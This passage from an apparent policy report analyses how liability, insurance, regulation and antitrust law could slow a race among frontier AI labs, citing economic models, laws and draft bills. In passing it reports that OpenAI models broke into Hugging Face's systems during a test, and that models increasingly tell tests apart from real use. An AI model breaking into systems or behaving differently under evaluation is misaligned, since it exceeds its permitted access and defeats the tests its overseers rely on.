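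It also depends on the same precautions preventing both small accidents and catastrophes. A company might spend its money on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect dangers that give no warning. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, so a $5 billion punitive award would usually require harm of more than $500 million.

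The most serious difficulty is secrecy. Weil's rule is meant to cover events like the break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, but a company that expected to pay billions for disclosing one would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The rule would work better alongside a duty to report accidents and heavy penalties for hiding them.

### How insurance can fail

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Nuclear insurers did well without them, but they knew about the danger and reactor designs changed slowly. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers set fairly good prices for dangers they recognize, even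 with little data, but fail badly when they have not thought of the danger.

Even when insurers recognize a danger, they may find it hard to price for a particular company. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, expect insurers of AI to rely on crude measures such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Trout replies that such pricing would at least discourage companies from expanding too fast. But if the premium depends only on size, a safety programme would not lower it.

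Capacity is a harder limit. The $400 billion of cover that makes the programme worth buying is twenty times the most any company can insure today. It is also more than a third of the roughly $1.1 trillion in capital behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States.

Insurers can cover a lot of risk with little capital when accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies for $1 billion each, and each company has a 1 percent chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, $5 billion is enough to pay them in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If all the companies use the same AI model and one flaw causes all the claims, the expected loss is still $1 billion a year, but the insurer needs $100 billion to pay them. The nuclear industry could spread a loss over 95 reactors, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, and the same disaster could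 ruin all of them.

Competition between insurers can also weaken their checks on AI companies. An insurer that inspects thoroughly has higher costs, and once it has made a customer safer, a rival can win that customer with a lower price. In a new market, insurers may underprice policies to gain customers and collect data about claims. Trout therefore prefers one insurer for the whole industry. Insurance is meant to leave competition between AI companies alone, but it may require restricting competition between their insurers.

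A government could insure companies where private insurers won't. Trout suggests it charge each company according to its risk and spend the money on safety, which would amount to a tax on risk. But it might charge every company the same, as Michigan's fuel tank fund did, and so remove the reason to be careful.

Charging for risk also leaves the prize for arriving first in place. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is still 33 percent when each lab takes into account all the harm its speed could do to the other labs. A charge that also covered the harm to everyone else would slow the labs further, but it would have to be very large.

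Insurance is no use against human extinction, because an insurer that would never have to pay a claim has no reason to charge for the risk. A tax could still charge for it, because the company would pay in advance. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1 million a year, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives a year. A tax that valued each life at $1 million, far less than governments usually do, would come to $8 billion a year, which a company with $10 billion in assets could pay only once. For a risk like that, a tax set at the full expected loss would work much like a ban.

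## Bind every competitor to the same rules

Charging companies for risk makes speed more expensive, but each company still chooses its own speed partly in response to its rivals. A common rule binds them all to the same choice. If the law makes every company buy the $200 million safety programme, they can all raise prices by about the same amount to pay for it. Companies can even earn more under such a rule. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a law that made both companies test first would raise each one's expected profit from $175 million to $225 million.

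### Fixing safety effort, release or speed

A rule can set the amount of safety work, the timing of releases, or the speed of development, and companies will compete harder on whatever it leaves open. The labs in Gan's model respond to a required safety budget by speeding up. If regulators test only the models that go on sale, a company can keep a stronger one in-house and use it to build the next. A rule on speed alone gives everyone more time for safety work but doesn't make anyone do it.

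The right time for a safety check depends on when the harm can start. An aircraft endangers few people until it flies, so testing before release suits it well. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and one of them was unreleased, so a check at release would have come too late.

| Tool | Effect on the gain from going faster | What an inspector has to see | How a company could get round it |
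|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | Little | Whether the company follows the prescribed method | Meet the letter of an outdated standard |
| Testing before release | Ends the gain from selling untested products, but not from developing early | The finished model | Use the model in-house, or tune it to the tests |
| Licences | Large only if the regulator sometimes refuses one | The company's plans, security and staff | Move the work to an unlicensed affiliate |
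| Limits on computing power or research share | Large, because money no longer buys as much speed | Data centres and what runs on them | Find methods that need less computing, or call capability research safety research |
| Waiting periods | Moderate, because they slow each generation but the leader stays ahead | When a model finished training and who used it for what | Make many small improvements, each too small to count |
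| Bans | Removes it, if the ban reaches every competitor | Any project big enough to matter, anywhere | Stop just short of the definition, or hide |

The tools that do most to slow a race also require the most intrusive inspection. Anyone can check whether a product is on sale, but to check how a lab divides its computing power, an inspector needs the lab's records and a way to tell safety experiments from capability experiments.

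### Why it can pay to adopt a dangerous technology slowly

Delaying a technology deprives the public of whatever good it would have done, so a rule on speed needs a justification. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) justify such a rule on the grounds that people learn over time whether a technology is dangerous, and may be unable to undo the harm by the time they find out.

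In their model, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new one will have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable that technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Schools that rely on language models, for example, might be unable to give them up even after learning that they harm students. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

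In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, a 5 percent chance each year that it arrives. By their formula, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after forty. They also assume that half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The best plan under these assumptions adopts the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first. It covers the whole economy in about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

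A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of its value also lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. In sectors where the possible damage is smaller than what the technology would produce, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Private companies adopt too fast because each counts only the damage it would bear itself. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a company that bears the square root of the total, so that if the damage is four times its output, it pays for twice its output. With their numbers, the share of sectors using the new technology after 30 years would be:

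| | Technology improves 2.6% a year | Technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | 29% | 14% |
| Companies decide for themselves | 92% | 37% |

Companies may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, which would then be among the first to adopt it. A single tax rate would delay everyone without changing the order. A separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage its companies don't bear, would correct both the order and the timing. If the government can't set so many rates, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it knows more.

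The excessive speed in this model comes entirely from the externality, not from competition, because each sector has one company and there is no prize for arriving first. A race between companies would make adoption faster still. The model covers how fast people adopt a technology, rather than how fast labs develop it, and it measures disaster in lost output, which is a poor measure of extinction. Its most questionable assumption may be that people learn about the danger just by waiting, however few of them use the technology. If they learn mostly by using it, early adoption in a few sectors is a useful experiment.

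### Regulating a company that knows more than the regulator

A regulator who sets the pace has to rely on what companies reveal. *Robust Technology Regulation*, a 2024 paper, points out that labs are among those best placed to learn what a technology will do, but have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully to a regulator who wants less development than they do. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a tax on risk falls short of the best outcome because developers disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot observe what each of them expects. The paper proposes that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial in a restricted setting, called a sandbox, and use the results to decide whether the product goes on sale.

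Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by doing. They recommend a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows. The cap stops the company from going too fast, and if private information makes the company go slower than the cap, the slower pace is also better for society, because in the model the company is always at least as willing to take risks as society is.

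Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy guarantees a better worst-case result than the adaptive cap, whatever the company knows or wants. The adaptive cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. That matters for any rule meant to last many years, but they assume that the regulator always acts in society's interest and can see exactly how far the company has gone.

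Joshua Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) defends the opposite approach. It finds that liability after the harm does better than restrictions beforehand in many scenarios, depending on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. This is a weak argument against acting early to prevent a catastrophe that the responsible company could never pay for.

### Rules in force in Europe and California

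The European Union's AI Act regulates AI largely by use, with demanding duties for uses such as hiring, policing and running power grids. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The Act places other duties on companies that make the most powerful models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these. The companies must test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious accidents. They do most of the testing themselves, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales and can order a model off the European market.

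Losing European customers is a real penalty, but the Act does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. A company could delay its European release and carry on elsewhere. It could also keep its strongest model for internal research, and the Act covers internal models much less clearly than models on sale.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does little to reduce the gain from going faster, since a company can write a framework that lets it move quickly.

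The framework a company publishes also doesn't have to be the one it mainly works from. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will give the law one version and keep another "for real". A company may have two documents in good faith because it wants its voluntary policy to go further than the law, but the law would then enforce only the weaker one.

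### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
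- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Unlike the narrower product rules, the Accord covers training as well as release. But it creates no legal duty or penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, give it a narrow question, and truthfully announce that it had passed.

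The Accord also doesn't change the reward for arriving first, so Gan expects it to leave the race as it was. It may be most useful as a draft for firmer rules. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The draft Great American AI Act

Two members of the US House, a Republican and a Democrat, had already drafted a version that would be legally binding. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft dated June 2, uses the same size thresholds as California. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Twice a year, they would have to give an auditor licensed by a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their records, staff and systems.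 The auditor would judge whether the framework was good enough and whether the company followed it.

Under the draft's unusual test, a company's precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that brings $3 billion a year in benefits and an expected loss of $1 billion would pass, even if its maker refused a $200 million programme that would halve the expected loss. The draft would stop models that are expected to do more harm than good, but it would not make companies buy every precaution worth its price.

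The draft would change the pace of development very little. The audits follow a set schedule, and a company may publish its risk report on the day it releases a model. Fines for breaking the transparency rules are at most $1 million a day for each violation, or $30 million for one that lasts a month. In Gan's model, a lab with $1 trillion at stake loses $25 billion in expected winnings by waiting a month. Europe's maximum fine, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, is also far below that. Fines of this size can make a company file its reports, but only a power to stop the work could outweigh the incentive to keep going.

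A company would choose its own auditor, which encourages it to look for a lenient one. The draft partly addresses this by revoking an auditor's licence if the models it has approved fail the test. Anthropic's proposal from the same month goes further and would have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Obernolte and Trahan's definitions leave a larger gap. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had no product to sell yet would fall outside the rules, however powerful its models.

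### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved toward rules that act on speed itself. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared AI models to airliners and asked for compulsory testing by outsiders, with a government power to block a release. On November 30 he set out five principles for a law covering only the leading developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives them in detail:

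- Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release.
- Outside evaluators work inside every leading company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do at banks.
- A much more capable model goes through a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend, before anyone uses it to advance the next models. Safety work is exempt.
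- Regulators stop the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period would slow every lab, but a lab that finished a model two weeks before its rival would also finish waiting two weeks earlier and keep its lead. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of the extra year in Gan's model, which was far from enough. Companies could also shorten the effective wait by spreading one large improvement over several models, none of them "much more capable" than the last, or by counting borderline research as safety work. Embedded evaluators would have some chance of noticing this, but a regulator who saw only finished models would have almost none.

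Giving a regulator the power to stop models whose abilities outpace their safety measures would do more. A lab that reached a dangerous level of ability first would gain much less from hurrying if it couldn't use the model until its safety work caught up. The effect would resemble the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that a regulator would enforce it.

The effect then depends on where the levels are set, and Amodei proposes no figures. Regulators would also have to measure ability reliably, which is harder now that models are better at telling a test from real use. thezvi raises the open question of who would audit the risk assessments.

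### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal department to oversee the field. When Amodei published his principles, Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

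A ban that held would remove the gain from speed more completely than any other rule, because a company cannot profit from being first to build something that nobody is allowed to build. But the line is hard to draw. If the law forbids only superintelligence itself, companies can race to get as close to it as possible, and a mistake at that point may be irreversible. The precursor traits are meant to stop them earlier, but the earlier the line, the more useful AI the law bans. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) makes that objection in its title.

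In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei's waiting period targets the same process, and he too distinguishes AI that helps human researchers from AI that replaces them. But he would allow the process if humans had a few months to check each step, while Casar would ban it.

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection is strong against a ban in one country but much weaker if every capable country enforces the ban. An international ban would need inspectors who could find hidden projects abroad, while a domestic ban could start with a few well-known companies.

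### What common rules cost

Paperwork takes a larger share of revenue from small companies. If audits and reports cost $10 million a year, they take 2 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales and 0.02 percent from one with $50 billion, which is one reason critics say that such rules protect incumbents. Thresholds exempt most small companies but leave gaps like the one for laboratories without revenue. A threshold based on computing power also lets through more dangerous models each year, as developers learn to build more capable models with less computing power.

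Rules also become outdated for other reasons. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add duties for powerful general models during the negotiations. Amodei says Anthropic asked only for transparency at first because of this kind of problem. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers.

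The opposite mistake is to require checks that nobody can yet perform. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the main requirements of one proposed federal framework relied on things that did not exist, including measures of recursive self-improvement and a body of certified assessors. An adjustable rule, like Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap, stays useful longer than a fixed one, but it gives officials more discretion.

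Strict rules may also push work abroad. A company can't escape a rule on sales by moving its headquarters, because it still needs the customers, but it can move a training run to a data centre in another country. Foreign competitors could also catch up during a delay. If the nearest one were six months behind and kept its pace, a delay of 126 days would use up about two-thirds of the lead. Amodei would therefore combine his rules with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's use of foreign data centres. Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

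Finally, the officials who write and enforce the rules also have short horizons. A president who serves four years is no more likely to see a rare disaster while in office than a chief executive who leaves after four. The harms of delay, such as slower growth or a shrinking lead over China, show up much sooner. The drafting of Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI fits this pattern. The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Earlier drafts said 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant who attributes the postponement to objections from industry.

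Officials can also misuse the power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump turned voluntary review into the equivalent of a licensing system, deciding which models companies could release and when, in near-total secrecy and without authority from Congress. A president could use this power to favour friendly companies, and a cautious official could use it to block anything new. Published standards, a right of appeal and a narrow list of risks would limit both kinds of abuse, and Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. But these safeguards would not make an official act early on a danger that will probably arrive under a successor.

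Obernolte and Trahan's transparency rules, and the Center that would license the auditors, would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The expiry date would force lawmakers to revise rules that have aged, but it would also leave only about two years of audits, because large developers would have a year before their first one. A company that disliked the system could spend those two years lobbying for it to end.

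## Allow competitors to agree on restraint

Passing a common rule through a legislature can take years, but the leading AI companies could agree among themselves within weeks to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a convincing promise might be enough to start them pacing. But *antitrust law*, which prohibits agreements and mergers that restrain competition, treats a promise between competitors to hold back their products as one of the most serious violations.

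### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are *illegal per se*. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, the court normally won't consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs their effects. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also brings benefits, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. Plaintiffs seldom win these cases, so a company's lawyers care which test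 a court would use. Companies that lose pay three times the damage they caused, and executives can go to prison for the most blatant agreements.

Under US antitrust law, competitors can't justify an agreement to restrain competition just by arguing that it improves safety. A society of engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public.

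*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about college football on television, offers the labs a better argument. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it weighed the effects anyway because sports teams have to agree on some things to play each other. The labs would need to persuade a judge that advanced AI is similar because nobody could sell it safely without some joint limits. Even then they might lose, as the NCAA did.

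### How a court would see a pause

Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) applies these rules to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a company whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and tells its competitors, which stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, because Section 1 covers only agreements. If they all sign a contract to stop together, a court might call it illegal per se. The companies could instead each sign a separate contract with one auditor, who would run the tests and call the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

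The measures that would make a pause work also increase its legal risk. No lab can trust the others to stop without firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, and all of these help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

A judge would also have good economic reasons to be suspicious. A new model mostly replaces its maker's previous one, so labs that delay together can sell their old models for longer and put off the cost of training new ones. Gan's common rule is the pace that maximizes the labs' joint value. A cartel (a group of competitors that agree to restrict competition) also tries to maximize its members' joint value, so an outsider could struggle to tell whether the labs had slowed down out of fear or for profit.

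Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress ordered the pause, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring.

### The law for joint research

Congress has loosened antitrust law for competitors before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, which has covered joint production since 1993, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Three labs that wanted to jointly study how to detect deception by AI models would therefore face little antitrust risk.

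The labs could not use the Act to slow down. Its definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, and a pacing agreement is meant to do exactly that. The law firm Holland & Knight concludes that the Act and similar laws give such agreements only partial protection. The firm expects courts to treat companies more favorably if they fund safety research together but set their own timetables.

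Joint research can also weaken competition between the partners. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) examined ventures registered under the Act and found signs of collusion in markets where many ventures linked direct competitors at the same time. Ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make them more efficient.

### The bill, the essay and the lawsuit

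In the week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would let companies share information about certain AI dangers, including theft by a hostile state, help with weapons and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice naming the danger and the restriction.

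Reducing the danger would have to be practically the only purpose of such an agreement, and in a lawsuit the companies would have to prove this. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that failed this test, or one that was likely to increase the overall danger, perhaps by letting a careless foreign lab catch up.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign labs that copy American models, and lists Google among the bill's supporters. It describes the second exemption as covering limits on the deployment of high-risk models, but the bill's text also covers limits on development and training.

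In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if the other labs did not. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to development, and after that governments would try to bring in China. According to Holland & Knight, the limits could cover the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

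OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself, and he promised to admit evaluators too (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). But two days later he wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). On September 15 OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about safety for several weeks (The Straits Times, *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*).

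Altman was probably right that the talks needed no waiver. Antitrust experts cited in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed out that American regulators had already said companies may share information about cybersecurity. The evaluators needed no waiver either, since each lab can admit them on its own. The second step of Amodei's plan is different, because rivals that jointly limited their training would be restricting output. A waiver for "conversations" might not protect that agreement, and without the agreement the conversations would do little to slow anyone down.

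On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and seek triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. The plaintiffs accept that the safety concerns may be sincere. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, so asking for permission can create evidence against a company.

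American courts can infer an agreement from a public invitation that competitors then follow. But endorsing an essay is weak evidence of a deal to limit training, and Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers got worse AI than they otherwise would have. Part of their account begins with the July joint letter, which asked the government for help, and American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. The case would be much stronger if the labs had signed the agreement Amodei proposed.

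The Trump administration was hostile to the waiver. Trump called fears about AI a hoax. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October 7 the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out.

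When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust specialists in November, most also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The regulators had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had published no replacement by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*. Guidance would help with safety talks and joint testing, but it would help less with a pause, because it doesn't bind courts and private plaintiffs could still sue.

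By November 30 Amodei was asking for binding law. He argued that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A waiver can't solve that problem, because it permits an agreement without making anyone join.

### Europe

An American waiver would not protect the labs in the European Union, where all of them sell. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and lists limits on "technical development" as an example. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its annual worldwide sales, so a company that sells $50 billion a year could be fined up to $5 billion.

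The EU treaty exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable and real competition remains. Until 2004 companies could ask the Commission to confirm that they qualified. Now they must judge for themselves. Constantin points out that the only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers environmental sustainability.

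That safe harbour would be a sensible model for AI. Any competitor may take part, nobody outside has to comply, and members may always go beyond the standard. Members may exchange only the commercial information necessary for the standard. But a pause by the leading labs would fail another condition, which requires either that the agreement does not noticeably raise prices or reduce quality, or that its members have at most a fifth of the market.

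### Whether restraint protects the leaders

Critics from left and right argue that the labs want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they too want a way to hold safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

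Costs are one way this could happen. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators and asked governments to make its competitors do the same. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls this raising rivals' costs. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September. The same amount would be 40 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, although a smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators.

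The best evidence that companies use safety rules in this way comes from the building materials industry. In 1980 an American fire safety association was about to approve a proposal to let builders run electrical wires through plastic pipe. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 new members to vote against the proposal at the annual meeting, and it lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a plastic pipe maker's right to damages in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Anthropic's motives may be different, but a group of established labs that decided which models were safe enough would have the same opportunity to block rivals.

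The charge is much weaker against an agreement that binds only the labs that sign it. If only the leaders slow down, the other labs gain time to catch up and perhaps some of the leaders' customers. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, still attacked the waiver, but he objected to a few large companies writing the rules for everyone.

An antitrust exemption and regulation are more worrying together, as Ferguson said. Labs that have agreed to slow down lose ground to any that haven't, so they have a strong reason to ask the government to bind everyone else too. Someone who sincerely feared a race would want the same thing, so it is better to judge the proposed terms than the labs' motives.

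An antitrust waiver could cover only safety, require officials to attend meetings, expire on a fixed date and let newcomers join. Past agreements show how well these safeguards work.

### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

Diesel cars can remove most of the poisonous nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which the driver has to refill. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about these systems. From 2009 to 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. Each also let the others know that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology would have allowed it.

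In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission had never before punished companies for colluding only on technical development, without fixing prices or dividing markets.

This case shows the risk of a waiver that covers "safety" in general. In discussions about pollution control, the carmakers' engineers had agreed on a ceiling for their precautions. AI companies in a safety forum could likewise settle on a modest amount of testing that none of them would exceed. A waiver should therefore allow companies to agree on minimum precautions and maximum speed, but never on maximum precautions.

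The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' joint work, namely that on a standard filler neck for the tanks, the quality of the liquid and software for dosing it.

Sharing safety technology can also remove the reward for inventing it. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a patent-sharing agreement to delay pollution-control equipment, since none of them could gain by being first. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge. Labs that had to share every safety technique might slow their safety work, just as publishing capability findings slows capability research in Gan's model.

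Competitors who meet about safety could also agree on prices, especially if the same people handle both. *Price-Fixing Overcharges* (Connor 2014) collected about 2,000 estimates of how much cartels raised prices and found a median of 23 percent. *How Much Do Cartel Overcharge?* (Boyer and Kotchoni 2015) corrected for biases in such estimates and put the typical figure at about 16 percent. If a lab's customers would otherwise pay $50 billion a year, overcharges of 16 to 23 percent would add $8 billion to $11.5 billion. These figures indicate what customers could lose if a waiver led to price-fixing, not the cost of a slowdown.

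### When the United States suspended antitrust law

In June 1933, during the worst year of the Great Depression, Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act. It exempted companies from antitrust law if they followed a "code of fair competition" for their industry. These codes usually raised wages and often limited price-cutting or output. Within about a year, more than 500 industries had codes.

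The Act had most of the safeguards that people now propose. Officials had to approve each code, the law barred codes that promoted monopoly or oppressed small companies, and the scheme was due to expire after two years. But trade associations drafted most of the codes, and the officials, who had to process hundreds of them, depended on information from the industries. In 1934 a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow reported that large companies had used the codes against small ones.

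The Supreme Court struck down the scheme in May 1935, weeks before it would have expired. Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, argue that its effects lasted much longer, because the government brought few antitrust cases for several years and new labour law kept wages high. They estimate that these policies explain about 60 percent of the gap between the economy's output in the later 1930s and its earlier trend.

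Economists dispute that figure. Eggertsson (2012), in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, concludes that the Act helped the recovery, because prices had been falling and a policy that made people expect them to rise encouraged spending. We can learn little about AI from the Act's effects on the whole economy, because a waiver for a few labs would be far smaller. The history of its safeguards is more relevant. Officials approved what the industries wanted, and a ban on harming small companies did not protect them.

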